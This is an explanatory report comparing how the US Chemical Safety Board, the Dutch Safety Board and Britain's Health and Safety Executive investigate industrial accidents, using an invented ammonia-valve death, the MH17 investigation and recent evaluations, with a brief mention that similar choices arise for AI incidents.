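# Industrial accident investigation bodies: the Dutch Safety Board, Britain's Health and Safety Executive and the US Chemical Safety Board compared

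## What does an accident investigation body do, and what is the US Chemical Safety Board?

An accident investigation body is a public organisation that works out why a serious accident happened and recommends changes to prevent another. The best known investigate air crashes. Some countries also have them for refineries, chemical plants and fuel depots, but governments have given the job to different kinds of organisation. The United States has a board for chemical accidents alone, the Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB). The Netherlands has one board, the Dutch Safety Board, for nearly every sector. Britain leaves most of the work to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Great Britain's workplace safety regulator, which also prosecutes companies that break the rules. Governments now face the same choice over AI incidents, meaning events in which the development, use or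 malfunction of an AI system leads to harm. Some definitions also include near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not.

### Two investigations of the same accident

In an invented case, a fertiliser plant needs to replace a valve on an ammonia pipe. A supervisor signs a permit stating that the pipe is empty, but it still contains ammonia because another valve upstream, which everyone at the plant trusts, has leaked for weeks. When a mechanic loosens the bolts, ammonia sprays out and kills him. The cloud drifts across a main road and puts four drivers in hospital. Two investigators arrive the next morning with different aims.

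One of them is running an enforcement investigation to find out whether anyone broke the law. It can lead to orders, fines or prosecution. She starts from a legal duty and looks for proof that someone breached it. She asks whether the company had to isolate the pipe before the job, whether it did so, and whether the supervisor knew the permit was wrong when he signed it. She takes the permit, the training records and formal statements, and she logs everyone who handles the leaking valve so that a court will accept it as evidence. The public may later see a penalty notice, a charge or a judgment, but if the company pleads guilty early, much of what she learned may never become public.

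Her colleague is running a safety investigation, an inquiry into why the accident happened that is meant to prevent another, not to settle blame or liability. He wants to know why a careful supervisor believed the pipe was empty. Suppose he learns that the plant relied on a single closed valve to hold back the ammonia, that the law and the industry standard both allow this, and that valves of this type often leak after ten years. He also learns that mechanics at a sister plant had two near misses with the same valve and told nobody, because a clean record earned them a bonus. To find all this out, he needs design drawings, maintenance histories, a laboratory test of the valve and people who will talk to him frankly. He publishes a full account with recommendations, which are changes that an investigation body asks a company, regulator or government to make but cannot compel. He might ask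 the company to fit a second valve and the standards committee to stop accepting a single valve.

Enforcement and safety investigations differ most when nobody broke the law. If using a single valve was legal, the enforcement case is reduced to a faulty permit or disappears, but the safety investigator has found the problem most worth fixing. The CSB says Congress kept it separate from the regulators so that it could investigate a release whether or not the release violated any rule.

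After a fatal fire in 2022 at what was then the BP-Husky refinery in Ohio, the CSB recommended that refineries adopt policies for managing chemical overflows safely. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal regulator of workplace safety, separately proposed more than $156,000 in penalties against BP for failures in its safety procedures, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Trump Threatens Key OSHA Ally With Plan for Chemical Safety Cuts* (2025).

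Safety investigators look for root causes, the underlying technical, organisational or regulatory conditions whose correction would prevent similar accidents. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich democracies, sets out what this requires in its guiding principles on chemical accidents, now in their third edition. An investigator who finds human error has to establish what produced it, such as overwork, an unworkable procedure, a badly designed control panel, or pressure on a manager to put output ahead of safety. The OECD also wants the final report to list the explanations that investigators rejected, with reasons. This is useful because people who settle on a theory early tend to collect the evidence that fits it.

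Running both inquiries at once causes two problems. Both investigators need to examine the same valve, but only one can cut it open first. The dead mechanic's workmates may also speak freely to an investigator who only wants to fix the valve, but say nothing to one who might charge their supervisor. If the first investigator's notes reach the second, the workmates will soon stop talking to either. Yet the two inquiries are never completely separate. The OECD holds that an investigation should not set out to allocate blame, but it accepts that the conclusions may lead to enforcement and asks only that the people involved know this.

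### The Chemical Safety Board

Congress created the CSB in the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990, but the agency did not start work until January 1998. Congress modelled it on the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates air, rail, road, marine and pipeline accidents. Congress had made the NTSB fully independent of the Department of Transportation so that it could examine the department's rules and conduct. The CSB is likewise independent of OSHA and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the two main federal regulators of chemical plants, and can examine their rules and conduct.

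The CSB's remit covers accidental chemical releases at fixed industrial sites that cause a death, a serious injury or substantial property damage. Owners must report such a release within eight hours, and the threshold for property damage is $1 million, according to the CSB's *FY 2022–2026 Strategic Plan*. The agency receives far more reports than it can investigate. Its *FY 2025 Performance and Accountability Report* (2026) lists 120 reported incidents and six new investigations in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025.

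Choosing which accidents to investigate is therefore a large part of the CSB's job. The agency says Congress requires it to investigate any release that kills or seriously injures a member of the public, but in practice its staff screen every report and pick the incidents most likely to yield lessons for other plants. In January 2025 the agency began publishing short summaries of incidents it lacked the resources to attend. The first three volumes cover 81 incidents that did not receive a full investigation, with 14 deaths and more than $3.5 billion in property damage.

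When the CSB does investigate, the Clean Air Act allows its investigators to enter the site of a release, inspect records and equipment, take samples, and subpoena testimony and documents. They interview witnesses, send samples and damaged equipment to independent laboratories, and draft a report, which the board members adopt or reject by vote. The four reports that the board released in fiscal year 2025 took between 365 and 465 days from the first site visit. Bloomberg Government gave the usual time as six months to a year, which looks optimistic by comparison.

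The CSB cannot punish anyone with fines or citations, and it does not write regulations. The Clean Air Act bars the use of its conclusions, findings and recommendations in lawsuits for damages. WSWS (2025), a socialist news site, noted that CSB reports carry a standard disclaimer saying so. If the fertiliser plant were in Ohio, the mechanic's widow could read the CSB's account of why he died, but her lawyer would have to prove the case from other evidence.

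This is hard on the widow, but there are two practical reasons for it, given in *Recommendations for Establishing Process Safety Investigation Boards* (2014), a white paper by the American Institute of Chemical Engineers and its Center for Chemical Process Safety (AIChE/CCPS) for countries considering such a body. Companies cooperate more readily if what they reveal to the board is not used against them in a private suit, and a small staff of experts could otherwise spend all its time answering lawyers.

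The law provides for five CSB board members, including the chairperson. The president nominates them, and the Senate confirms them for fixed five-year terms. The board now has two members, chairperson Steve Owens and Sylvia Johnson, according to the CSB website. *The CSB's Fiscal Year 2026 Top Management Challenges* (2026), published in May by the EPA Office of Inspector General, which also audits the CSB, gives the same number. A third member, Catherine Sandoval, left on July 31, 2025, more than two years before her term was due to end, E&E News reported in *Chemical safety board member quits term early*. The board last had all five members in 2011.

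The CSB can still act with two members, because its rules lower the quorum to the number of members it has when there are fewer than three. But a tied vote blocks any action, so either member can veto a report. According to the EPA Office of Inspector General, a single remaining member could approve the budget but not investigation reports or safety recommendations, which the agency exists to produce. The board could soon be in that position, because both current terms end in February 2027, as Safety+Health noted in *Inspector general says vacant seats may hinder Chemical Safety Board's effectiveness* (2026).

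The CSB replies that the vacancies have not stopped it from doing its core work. It says it issued 22 final reports in three years and, by December 2023, had cleared a backlog that dated in part from 2016. Two board members who agree can approve reports as quickly as five, possibly more quickly, but this record does not resolve the inspector general's concern about what happens when they disagree or leave.

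The Chemical Safety Board is small for a federal agency, with 42 full-time staff at the end of September 2025 and a budget of $14.4 million for that fiscal year. Congress gave it $14 million for fiscal year 2026 in a law that President Trump signed on January 23, according to King & Spalding's *Chemical Safety Board Retains Funding in FY 2026 Budget* (2026), although the White House had asked to close the agency. For fiscal year 2027, the White House again proposed no funding and a House committee again proposed $14 million, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Interior, Environment, and Related Agencies* (2026). Meanwhile, a stopgap law keeps federal spending at its existing level through December 11, 2026, as The Jerusalem Post reported in *Donald Trump signs bill to avert government shutdown before midterm elections*.

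### Three ways to assign the job

The CSB is a stand-alone sectoral board, an independent body that investigates accidents in one industry and has no regulatory powers. The Dutch Safety Board is a multi-sector board, which does the same in many fields. Britain relies on regulator-led investigation, in which the authority that sets or enforces the safety rules also investigates accidents. HSE's duties include enforcing the Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations (COMAH), which govern sites that hold large quantities of dangerous substances. After a very large accident, Britain can add a Major Incident Investigation Board, a temporary board with an independent chair, to oversee the regulators' investigation.

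| | United States | Netherlands | Great Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who investigates for safety | CSB | Dutch Safety Board | HSE, at times under a temporary board |
| Who can prosecute | The Justice Department; OSHA and EPA can impose penalties | The Public Prosecution Service | HSE itself in England and Wales; the Crown Office in Scotland |
| Sectors covered | Chemical releases at fixed sites | Nearly all | Most workplaces, including COMAH sites |
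| Who appoints the board | The president, with Senate consent | The Crown, on the government's proposal | Ministers |
| Who pays | Congress, year by year | The national budget | A government grant, plus charges to businesses |

All three countries run enforcement investigations, and in any of them a company that kills someone through negligence can end up in court. The countries differ in whether the people who explain the accident work for the organisation that might bring the case. Those people may also work for the organisation that inspected the plant the year before and found nothing wrong.

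### What the published advice recommends

In its principles, the OECD asks public authorities to make sure that somebody investigates, but leaves the choice between these designs to each country's legal system. It also says that investigations should be unbiased and that the public should be able to trust them. Agencies that work on the same accident should agree on who does what. Authorities should set criteria for choosing cases, get their findings to other companies that could use them, and have enough money to do this work. The OECD also makes public authorities responsible for seeing that someone acts on the recommendations. The CSB can track its recommendations and argue for them, but it cannot make anyone comply.

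The OECD suggests that after a significant accident, the investigation may pass to a group of experts that includes people who are not responsible for inspection and enforcement at the site. Britain's temporary boards fit that description fairly well. But it suggests this only "where appropriate", so a country that lets regulators investigate accidents at plants they inspect is still within the OECD's principles.

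AIChE/CCPS were much more definite and wanted a permanent board, with its own statute, that would investigate, make recommendations and draft its budget independently of every regulator and ministry. It should have at least five members, and an odd number to prevent tied votes. A high public official should nominate them and a separate body, such as a legislature, should approve them. Members should serve staggered terms of about five years so that the membership changes gradually. The law should state what skills they need and allow the removal of those who neglect the job. Permanent expert staff would do most of the investigating and would agree beforehand with other agencies on access to sites and the sharing of evidence. AIChE/CCPS suggested that a country not ready for this could start with a one-off expert panel after a major accident and see whether it wins public confidence.

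Most of this closely matches the CSB's statute, which is unsurprising because AIChE/CCPS drew on the experience of existing bodies, notably the NTSB and the CSB. The white paper is therefore weak evidence for the American design. It records what experienced practitioners thought sensible in 2014 and does not compare how safe plants became under different arrangements.

The CSB's experience since then gives mixed support to the AIChE/CCPS advice. It has the high-level appointments that AIChE/CCPS thought would earn a board public respect, but three seats stay empty when a president does not nominate members or the Senate does not confirm them. The board has an odd number of seats, but when only two are filled, the members can deadlock. Their terms are not staggered either. A simpler appointment procedure would have avoided some of these problems, though it might have given more control to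 whichever ministry ran it.

### Four things to compare

The OECD leaves the choice open and AIChE/CCPS mostly described one option, so comparing the three designs requires criteria, each based on something an outsider can check.

An investigation body is independent if people with a stake in its findings cannot direct it, cut off its money or overrule its conclusions. No regulator can do any of these to the CSB, but the president and the Senate can leave it without members, and Congress can leave it without funds. A statute that declares a body independent therefore does little to guarantee its independence.

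Breadth is the range of sectors that a body covers, and the CSB covers only one. If the fertiliser plant's ammonia had escaped from a train instead of a pipe, the NTSB would have investigated.

Specialist staff and cases per year are crude measures of expertise, and counting cases assumes that investigators improve with practice. The CSB employs chemical and mechanical engineers and industrial safety specialists, many of them with years in the chemical industry. It opened six cases and finished four in fiscal year 2025. However, its 42 staff include people who never visit an accident site, such as those who follow up recommendations, and a single refinery explosion can take more skill to investigate than several small leaks.

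Influence is the hardest to observe, because nobody can count the accidents that did not happen. The nearest substitute is to track what happens to recommendations. The CSB had issued 1,025 of them by the end of September 2025, but that number only measures output. It is more useful to know how many the recipients carried out, how long they took, and whether a whole industry changed its practice or only the plant where the accident happened.

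## How does the Dutch Safety Board work?

The Dutch Safety Board (Onderzoeksraad voor Veiligheid) has investigated accidents in nearly every part of Dutch life since 2005. Parliament created it partly in response to two disasters. In May 2000 a fireworks depot exploded in a residential district of Enschede, killing 23 people, and early on New Year's Day 2001 a café fire in Volendam killed 14. The Netherlands already had a Transport Safety Board and a temporary commission for defence accidents, which the government gazette lists as the board's two forerunners (Staatscourant, 2007). Neither had the authority to investigate an accident at a fireworks depot or a café, so the government appointed a special commission after each disaster.

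Schelfhout, de Craen and colleagues explain in *Evaluatie Onderzoeksraad voor Veiligheid* (2024), an evaluation by the consultancy AEF for the justice ministry, that parliament wanted one permanent, independent institute with a broad remit and strong legal powers, so that the country would no longer need a new commission for every disaster. In a 2002 memorandum to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house, the government argued that studying accidents and near-accidents yields much of the knowledge needed to prevent them.

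The *Transport Safety Board Act* (1998) had already put Dutch transport investigations under one board, but with separate chambers for shipping, air, rail and road. The new board has no such chambers, and its members now share responsibility for every report. The Institute for Government, a British think tank, argues in *The Dutch Safety Board* that a permanent body has the further advantage of being able to start work at once, whereas Britain loses time setting up each public inquiry.

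### What the law gives the Board

The Board's statute, the Kingdom of the Netherlands' *Kingdom Act concerning Safety Investigation Board* (2004), allows it to investigate only with the "exclusive aim of preventing future incidents or limiting the consequences thereof". Its remit is otherwise broad. An incident is any event that kills or injures someone, damages property or the environment, or creates a risk of doing so, so near misses count. The Board may study a category of incidents as well as a single one, and it may examine how the authorities dealt with the aftermath. It may not investigate riots, police operations or military action in war.

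The Act originally provided for five permanent members. The Board now has three, including the chair, and seven associate members, most of whom have other jobs and bring knowledge of particular fields. The Crown appoints them for four years, after consulting the Board, and can reappoint them once. It can dismiss a member only for unfitness, incompetence or another serious personal reason. An office of about 80 people carries out the investigations, and its head answers only to the Board.

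The Board has also had vacancies. From April 2023 to September 2024 it had only two permanent members, the same number as the CSB has today, and staff told Schelfhout and colleagues that this left the quality of the work vulnerable. But the associates, who have attended every meeting since the Board changed its practice, were still there to read and debate the drafts, whereas the CSB has no equivalent group.

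Under the Act, a decree published in the Staatsblad (2004) sets out which accidents the Board must investigate in aviation, shipping, rail and industry. In industry, the duty covers only specific occurrences in the petrochemical industry, according to the Dutch Safety Board's *Increasing safety through investigation*. The Board's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) records that only one of the 530 occurrence reports it received in 2025 came from industry, although it opened two industrial investigations that year and completed three.

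In all other cases, the Board decides what to investigate. Ministers, mayors and citizens can request an investigation but cannot require one. The Board looks mainly for situations in which people depend on a government, company or institution for their safety. It has investigated the collapse of a car park under construction at Eindhoven Airport, the dangers of New Year's Eve, and care for offenders with psychiatric disorders.

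### From the first call to the final report

If the fertiliser plant where the mechanic died were in the Netherlands, the Board could investigate whether or not the law required it to. Under the Board's rules (Staatscourant, 2005), the chair, or someone acting for the chair, must be told of a relevant accident immediately, so that the Board can decide at once if necessary. Investigators are on call day and night. They would drive to the plant and, without getting in the fire brigade's way, make a first survey of what happened and who else was investigating. The Board would then decide whether to open an investigation.

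The Board bases this decision on a written framework, introduced in 2019, with five headings: the legal mandate, safety, society, the administrative context and feasibility. In practice the members ask how serious the accident was, whether an investigation could make people safer, how much the public cares, and whether another organisation is already investigating. They also look for signs of a sector-wide weakness. The accident at the fertiliser plant would be a strong candidate, since other plants presumably rely on a single valve too, but a mechanic's fall from a sound ladder probably would not.

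The Board included the feasibility heading in its framework because it used to start one or more large investigations in a single meeting without properly consulting the people who would have to carry them out. Schelfhout and colleagues heard wide praise for the framework, but some interviewees wondered whether it ever changed a decision. Even with the framework, someone has to judge whether public concern outweighs a doubtful gain in safety.

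A legal duty to investigate does not always lead to a full inquiry. In shipping and aviation, if the cause is soon clear and there is little left to learn, the Board records the incident briefly in a periodic digest, which is how most of its cases end.

At the plant, investigators could enter the buildings, copy the maintenance records, take away computers and recordings, and remove the valve for testing. Everyone has to cooperate, and the Institute for Government puts the maximum penalty for refusing at three months in prison or a fine of €4,100. The fine would be too small to matter to a large chemical company, though an employee might take prison more seriously. In 2004 the Kingdom of the Netherlands also attached a fine of this category to lesser breaches of the Act, including a company's failure to answer a recommendation.

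The investigators would then interview the supervisor, the other mechanics and the managers, and assemble an account of the facts. To identify root causes from these facts, they use established methods such as AcciMap, in which an analyst charts the causes in layers, from the equipment at the bottom to company management, regulators and government at the top. The leaking valve would sit near the bottom, the bonus for a clean record further up, and the industry standard that accepted a single valve higher still.

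Several people are assigned to find fault with this analysis. Each team has a secretary who argues against it, and specialists in research methods question how the team reached its conclusions. For larger or unusual cases, the Board often sets up a supervisory committee of outside experts, which advises at several points, but the Board itself is responsible for the report. When Board members discuss a draft, they sometimes choose one member beforehand to argue against it.

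Before publication, the Board sends the draft report to the parties involved, who have several weeks to point out factual errors. It publishes their comments with its replies. Until 2019 it generally listed only the comments it had rejected, so readers could not see what a company had persuaded it to change. Outside criticism of its 2010 report on a Turkish Airlines crash led the Board to change this practice, and since mid-2020 it has also listed the comments it accepted and the resulting changes. This disclosure matters because there is no public hearing, and the comment stage is where a powerful company could quietly soften a report.

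The draft usually contains no recommendations, except in aviation, where European rules require them. In other fields, the Board discusses possible recommendations with the leaders of the organisations concerned at a meeting near the end of the process. It has sometimes consulted more widely. After a train crash at Voorschoten in 2023, for example, it asked train drivers whether its ideas would solve the problem they faced on the track. The Board then publishes the final report on its website, and the recipients of recommendations have six months to reply.

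### What the Board keeps secret

The Board promises confidentiality to people who give it statements. It uses the statements only for its own research, never publishes them, and anonymises anything it takes from them for the report. Nobody can obtain its investigation files through a freedom-of-information request. By law, the statements, the information the Board has collected and the documents it has drafted cannot serve as evidence in criminal, civil or disciplinary proceedings, or as the basis for an administrative penalty.

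This is broader than the American protection, which keeps the CSB's conclusions out of lawsuits for damages. A Dutch supervisor's statement to the Board cannot be used to convict him, fine him or take away his professional licence. He can still be prosecuted. Police and prosecutors can question him themselves and get the same permit from the plant, but they have to build their case without the Board's help.

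The Dutch Safety Board's *For Safety* (2023) makes an exception that allows the Board to give police and prosecutors limited, specific information in cases of murder, manslaughter, hostage-taking or terrorism, although one of the Board's leaflets promises without qualification that statements will not go to them. The exception matters little for industrial accidents, because manslaughter in Dutch law means an intentional killing, and causing death by negligence, the more likely charge after a chemical release, is a separate offence.

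The police and prosecutors do give the Board information, since they support its work where they can. Both sides may still need the same piece of evidence, such as a valve, at the same time. The Public Prosecution Service's *Instruction on the coordination protocol Safety Board for Safety* (2008) deals with such overlaps partly by setting rules for how the two organisations make further arrangements in a particular case.

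### Two investigations of flight MH17

The best-known test of this arrangement was a crime, the shooting down of Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine in July 2014. A missile hit the aircraft on its way from Amsterdam to Kuala Lumpur, killing all 298 people on board. Ukraine, which had the right to investigate a crash on its own territory, delegated the safety investigation to the Netherlands. The Institute for Government attributes the Board's leading role to the flight's departure from Amsterdam, but that cannot be the whole reason, because the 2004 Act covers air accidents abroad only when the aircraft is Dutch.

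The Board asked what had destroyed the aircraft and why it was flying over a war zone. In October 2015 it reported that the weapon was a Buk surface-to-air missile. Its recommendations on managing the risk of commercial flights over conflict zones influenced international aviation protocols, according to the Institute for Government. The Board left the question of who fired the missile to the Joint Investigation Team, a group of police and prosecutors from several countries. In November 2022 a Dutch court convicted three men, in their absence, of murder.

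Separating the safety investigation from the prosecution worked well here because they had to answer very different questions. An airline deciding whether to fly over a war zone needs to know how states assess the danger and whether they close their airspace, but gains little from knowing which commander was responsible. Prosecutors had to prove who was responsible, and that took seven years longer. If airlines had needed to wait for the verdict, the safety lessons would have come far too late.

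Safety and criminal investigations overlap more after an accident at a chemical plant than they did after the crash of flight MH17. If a supervisor wrongly believed a pipe was empty, for example, safety investigators mainly need to know why, and the answer may also decide whether he is guilty of a crime. MH17 therefore shows that the two investigations can run in parallel, but it is weaker evidence on whether a frightened employee will trust the arrangement.

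### Should there be a hearing?

Dutch accident investigations used to be less private. Under the 1998 Act, a chamber of the Transport Safety Board could hold a hearing, normally in public, where witnesses testified under oath. The parties involved could inspect and copy the accident documents beforehand. They also had a right to testify and could ask the chamber to hear other interested people.

Today's procedure does not let the public hear or question witnesses. The mechanic's widow would receive a report written by people she had perhaps never met, based on statements she could not read. She could not hear the plant manager answer questions or ask her own. If the single valve was legal and prosecutors brought no case, no one might ever have to explain themselves to her in public. The relatives of the MH17 victims could address a court only because there was a criminal trial.

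The usual argument for hearing witnesses in private is that they speak more freely. The Institute for Government gives this as the reason for the rule, and the Board argues that people can be completely honest only if honesty will not hurt them or their families. At the old public hearings, witnesses could refuse to give answers that might lead to prosecution or a lost civil case, so the person who knew most could stay silent. Neither organisation compares what witnesses tell the Board with what they said at public hearings, but the argument is plausible.

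In February 2021 parts of a Boeing 747's engine fell on Meerssen, a village near Maastricht Aachen Airport, injuring two people and damaging houses and cars. Residents wrote to the Dutch Safety Board to demand an investigation, some of them because of earlier incidents around the airport. The Board investigated but never interviewed them, partly because it thought its findings would do little for them directly. It later concluded that this was a mistake. The residents could have told it more about the effects on the village, and would have had more reason to trust the result.

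The confidentiality rules had not prevented those interviews. In another investigation, into the health risks of industrial emissions near plants such as the Tata Steel works, the Board sought out people living nearby. A board can keep what a supervisor tells it confidential and still hear from bereaved relatives and local residents. But it cannot easily let victims watch a company answer in public, and anyone who thinks they are entitled to that will find the Dutch model inadequate.

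### The one-year target

Under the Act, the Board must aim to publish its report on an individual incident within twelve months of the event. It often misses this target, which carries no penalty. Schelfhout and colleagues found that 84 per cent of the investigations completed in 2023 had taken less than a year, up from 51 per cent in 2019. But 156 of the 173 investigations completed in 2023 covered minor incidents that went into a digest, which makes the improvement less impressive.

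| Average duration in days | 2019 | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large investigations | 483 | 536 | 534 |
| Shorter investigations with their own report | 391 | 564 | 645 |
| Minor incidents recorded in a digest | 524 | 216 | 217 |

Large investigations were no faster in 2023 than in 2019, and shorter ones had become much slower. Part of that slowdown may be due to the Board clearing a backlog of shorter investigations, since finishing old cases raises the average. The CSB's recent reports took less time, but the comparison is rough at best because large Dutch investigations often cover a whole system, such as the government's handling of Covid-19.

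In a 2023 internal note, the Board mostly blamed itself for delays. Staff treated deadlines as loose because quality came first, they underestimated how much work a case would take, and assembling a team wasted time. Waiting for information from others and meeting international obligations added to the delay. The Meerssen report took more than two years. The aviation investigators had too many cases, the team changed along the way, and one investigator thought afterwards that they should have narrowed the question earlier and stuck to it.

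In 2022 the Board started a project to speed up its investigations. It proposed to decide the depth of each investigation and who would be on the team as early as possible, discuss scope and timing throughout, monitor progress better, and train more staff in project management. By 2023 it was working on everything except the training and reported a slight improvement. It also increasingly publishes an interim statement when an investigation is running late. This keeps the people waiting for the report informed, but it helps other plants with the same equipment only if the statement includes a warning.

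Some of the slowness comes from careful work. One interviewee called an average investigation a searching process with a lot of inefficiency in it, and thought the quality depended on that. The evaluators, however, urged the Board to treat timeliness as part of quality, because companies and ministries are more willing to act while an accident is still fresh in their minds.

### What the 2024 evaluations found

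The law requires an evaluation of the Board every five years, and Schelfhout and colleagues carried out the one covering 2019 to 2023. They described the Board as a strong institution with real authority. All the outsiders they interviewed praised the quality of its work, and nobody doubted that its reports were accurate and complete. This praise is good evidence of the Board's reputation but weaker evidence of its accuracy, since the evaluators relied on documents, interviews and three case studies and did not re-examine the Board's findings.

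The complaints were mostly about the Board's manner, which organisations under investigation found distant and sometimes intimidating. The Board sent them drafts without warning, so they had to find experts at short notice. One organisation waited anxiously until the day of publication for a verdict on its conduct, then discovered that the Board had decided to leave its role out of the investigation. Another interviewee compared the Board's style to throwing a stick into a henhouse and running away. Organisations wanted the Board to come back and tell them whether their changes were on the right track. The Board has resisted this because, if it approved a company's plan and the plan failed, it could hardly investigate the next accident there with an open mind.

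Staff said that writing recommendations was sometimes chaotic and less thorough than the research that came before it. The Board had separately commissioned the consultancy Berenschot to study what happened to its recommendations. Berenschot examined 51 investigations from 2018 to 2022 and concluded that recipients had followed 85 per cent of the recommendations. However, it counted a recommendation as followed if its content appeared in what the organisation wrote or said, so a company could qualify by rewriting a manual, even if nobody read it. Berenschot looked for deeper effects in only 11 cases, through interviews, and found that recommendations worked best when the Board had involved the recipients and understood their circumstances.

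The evaluators were most critical of how the Board chooses its cases. The Board claimed to be transparent about these choices, but it did not publish its selection framework and rarely explained why it had declined to investigate a case. It had also never defined the "safety gain" it looks for when choosing cases. Evaluators had asked for a definition in two earlier reviews, and the Board had replied that the legal definition of an incident was enough. The 2024 evaluators asked again and recommended publishing the framework. They also suggested that the Board consider a panel of outsiders to challenge its plans, because ministers have so little control over it.

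In the summer of 2025 the Board began a multi-year programme in response to the evaluations, covering its investigation process, its dealings with the outside world and its organisation. Its annual report for that year describes in general terms what it considers when deciding whether to investigate. The Board has also changed its core values from independence, transparency and expertise to "independent", "careful" and "dedicated". Its explanation of "careful" includes a promise to treat information confidentially.

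## How does Britain's Health and Safety Executive investigate accidents?

When someone dies at a chemical plant in Britain, HSE inspectors look for the cause and for breaches of the law at the same time, using the same evidence. HSE's *Investigation*, a procedure for its staff, gives the purpose of an investigation as finding out what happened and why, and taking enforcement action where appropriate. Britain has no counterpart to the Dutch Safety Board for industrial accidents.

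HSE also drafts safety regulations for ministers, advises companies, inspects workplaces and, in England and Wales, prosecutes. Local councils usually deal with shops, offices and warehouses instead, according to a guide by the insurer NFU Mutual, and a separate regulator covers nuclear sites.

At COMAH sites, HSE and an environmental regulator act together as the Competent Authority. This regulator is the Environment Agency in England, Natural Resources Wales in Wales and the Scottish Environment Protection Agency in Scotland. Sites with the largest quantities of dangerous substances must send the Competent Authority a safety report explaining how they prevent major accidents, and inspectors visit to check. After a major accident, the Competent Authority must analyse the technical, organisational and managerial causes and recommend ways to prevent another.

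If the fertiliser plant held enough ammonia, the Competent Authority would have examined its safety report before the mechanic died. The authority's staff might have noticed that the plant relied on a single valve, and they might have accepted this arrangement.

### From the first call to the courtroom

An employer must notify HSE of a death by the quickest practicable means. HSE staff who deal with hazardous installations then have one hour to decide whether to investigate, compared with three working days for a major injury. An inspector may not reach the plant that night, because HSE's major-incident plan guarantees telephone advice out of hours but not attendance. Under the plan, HSE expects most accidents with a single death to need only its normal response, while a larger event can occupy up to 20 inspectors. The ammonia release could receive either response, since it killed one person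 and put four drivers in hospital.

The police usually have overall charge during the emergency. HSE tells its inspectors to observe from a safe place, offer technical help if the emergency services ask for it, and avoid seeming to be in charge. Inspectors should not order that the scene be left undisturbed if this would delay a rescue. Once the site is under control, they can post such an order there and serve it on whoever runs the plant.

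When someone dies, the police lead the investigation at first. Under the work-related deaths protocol, an agreement between police, prosecutors, HSE and other regulators, detectives look for evidence of manslaughter while HSE provides technical expertise and looks for safety offences. The police and HSE should meet early with the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which decides on manslaughter charges in England and Wales. A company commits corporate manslaughter if someone dies because of a gross failure in how it ran its activities, and senior managers played a substantial part in that failure. At the fertiliser plant, detectives would want to know whether senior managers had heard about the leaking valve. If the police find too little evidence to support a manslaughter case, HSE takes over, which may happen within days or, in a complicated case, after years.

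Under section 20 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*, HSE's inspectors can enter a plant without a warrant, bring experts with them, take photographs and samples, copy records, and remove equipment such as a valve for testing. They can also require anyone who may have relevant information to answer questions and sign a declaration that the answers are true, and refusing is an offence.

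In return, no court can admit those compelled answers as evidence against the person who gave them or that person's spouse or civil partner. The protection covers no one else, so if a mechanic has to describe how his supervisor signed permits, his answers may help to convict the supervisor. A Dutch mechanic who said the same thing to the Dutch Safety Board would not have this worry. When investigators suspect a particular person of a crime, they interview that person under caution, and the suspect may stay silent.

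Inspectors can make a plant safer before the investigation ends. If an inspector believes that an activity involves a risk of serious injury, she can issue a prohibition notice that stops the work at once. She does not need to show that anyone broke the law, and the notice stays in force during an appeal unless a tribunal suspends it. For a less urgent breach, she can issue an improvement notice, which sets a deadline for fixing it. On the morning after the mechanic's death, she could stop all maintenance on ammonia pipes with only one valve holding back the contents, and a colleague could do the same at the sister plant. The CSB and the Dutch Safety Board could only recommend that the work stop.

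The valve would probably go to HSE's laboratory at Buxton in Derbyshire, where scientists test failed equipment and reconstruct explosions and collapses. When the evidence is complete, prosecutors ask whether there is a realistic prospect of conviction and whether prosecution would be in the public interest. In England and Wales, HSE can bring safety charges itself, but the Crown Prosecution Service brings manslaughter charges and usually takes on any related safety charges. In Scotland, the Crown Office decides on both.

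Safety offences are much easier to prove than manslaughter. Prosecutors must show that the employer exposed people to a risk, and the employer must then show that it did everything reasonably practicable to prevent it. Following an industry standard helps the defence but does not guarantee an acquittal, so a British court could convict the fertiliser company over its single valve even though the standard allowed it. Because the law is this broad, a British enforcement investigation covers more of what a safety investigator would want to know than one in a country with narrower rules.

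HSE does not normally publish a full report on why an accident happened. It usually issues a press notice after a conviction, and it can send the industry a safety alert at any time. An inquest may provide more information. In England and Wales, a coroner examines the death in public, normally with a jury if it happened at work. The mechanic's widow could question the plant manager at the inquest, which the Dutch procedure does not allow. But the coroner usually waits until any criminal case is over, which may take years.

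### How Britain brings in outsiders

If HSE inspected a plant before an accident and missed a problem with a valve, its investigators have to judge their own colleagues' work. Britain has several ways to make investigators more independent of those colleagues, but has seldom used them after industrial accidents.

| Route | Who starts it | Who does the work | Known use after industrial accidents |
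|---|---|---|---|
| Special report under section 14 | HSE | HSE staff, or an outsider HSE authorises | Includes Buncefield; no official tally |
| Inquiry under section 14 | HSE, with a minister's consent | A person appointed to hold it, normally in public | Best known from rail crashes in the 1990s |
| Major Incident Investigation Board | HSE | The regulators, under a board with an independent chair | Once, after the Buncefield fuel depot explosion of 2005 |
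| Statutory public inquiry | A minister | A chair whom the minister appoints | Apparently once under the current law, after a Glasgow factory explosion in 2004 |

Section 14 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* lets HSE investigate almost any accident it thinks worth investigating, even where another body enforces the law. HSE can write a special report itself or authorise someone else to do so. A full inquiry needs the Secretary of State's consent, and regulations can give the person holding the inquiry the power to summon witnesses and hear them under oath. Until 2008 these powers belonged to the Health and Safety Commission, a separate body that supervised HSE and then merged with it. HSE now decides whether to use them and how much of the resulting report to publish, even though the report may criticise HSE.

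The Major Incident Investigation Board has no statute of its own. At Buncefield, HSE and the Environment Agency investigated and kept the decision on whether to prosecute. The board oversaw their work and was told to examine how they had regulated the site. AIChE/CCPS wrote in 2014 that Britain sets up such boards "on rare occasions". The Buncefield board was the first with an independent chair, and there does not seem to have been another in the 21 years since.

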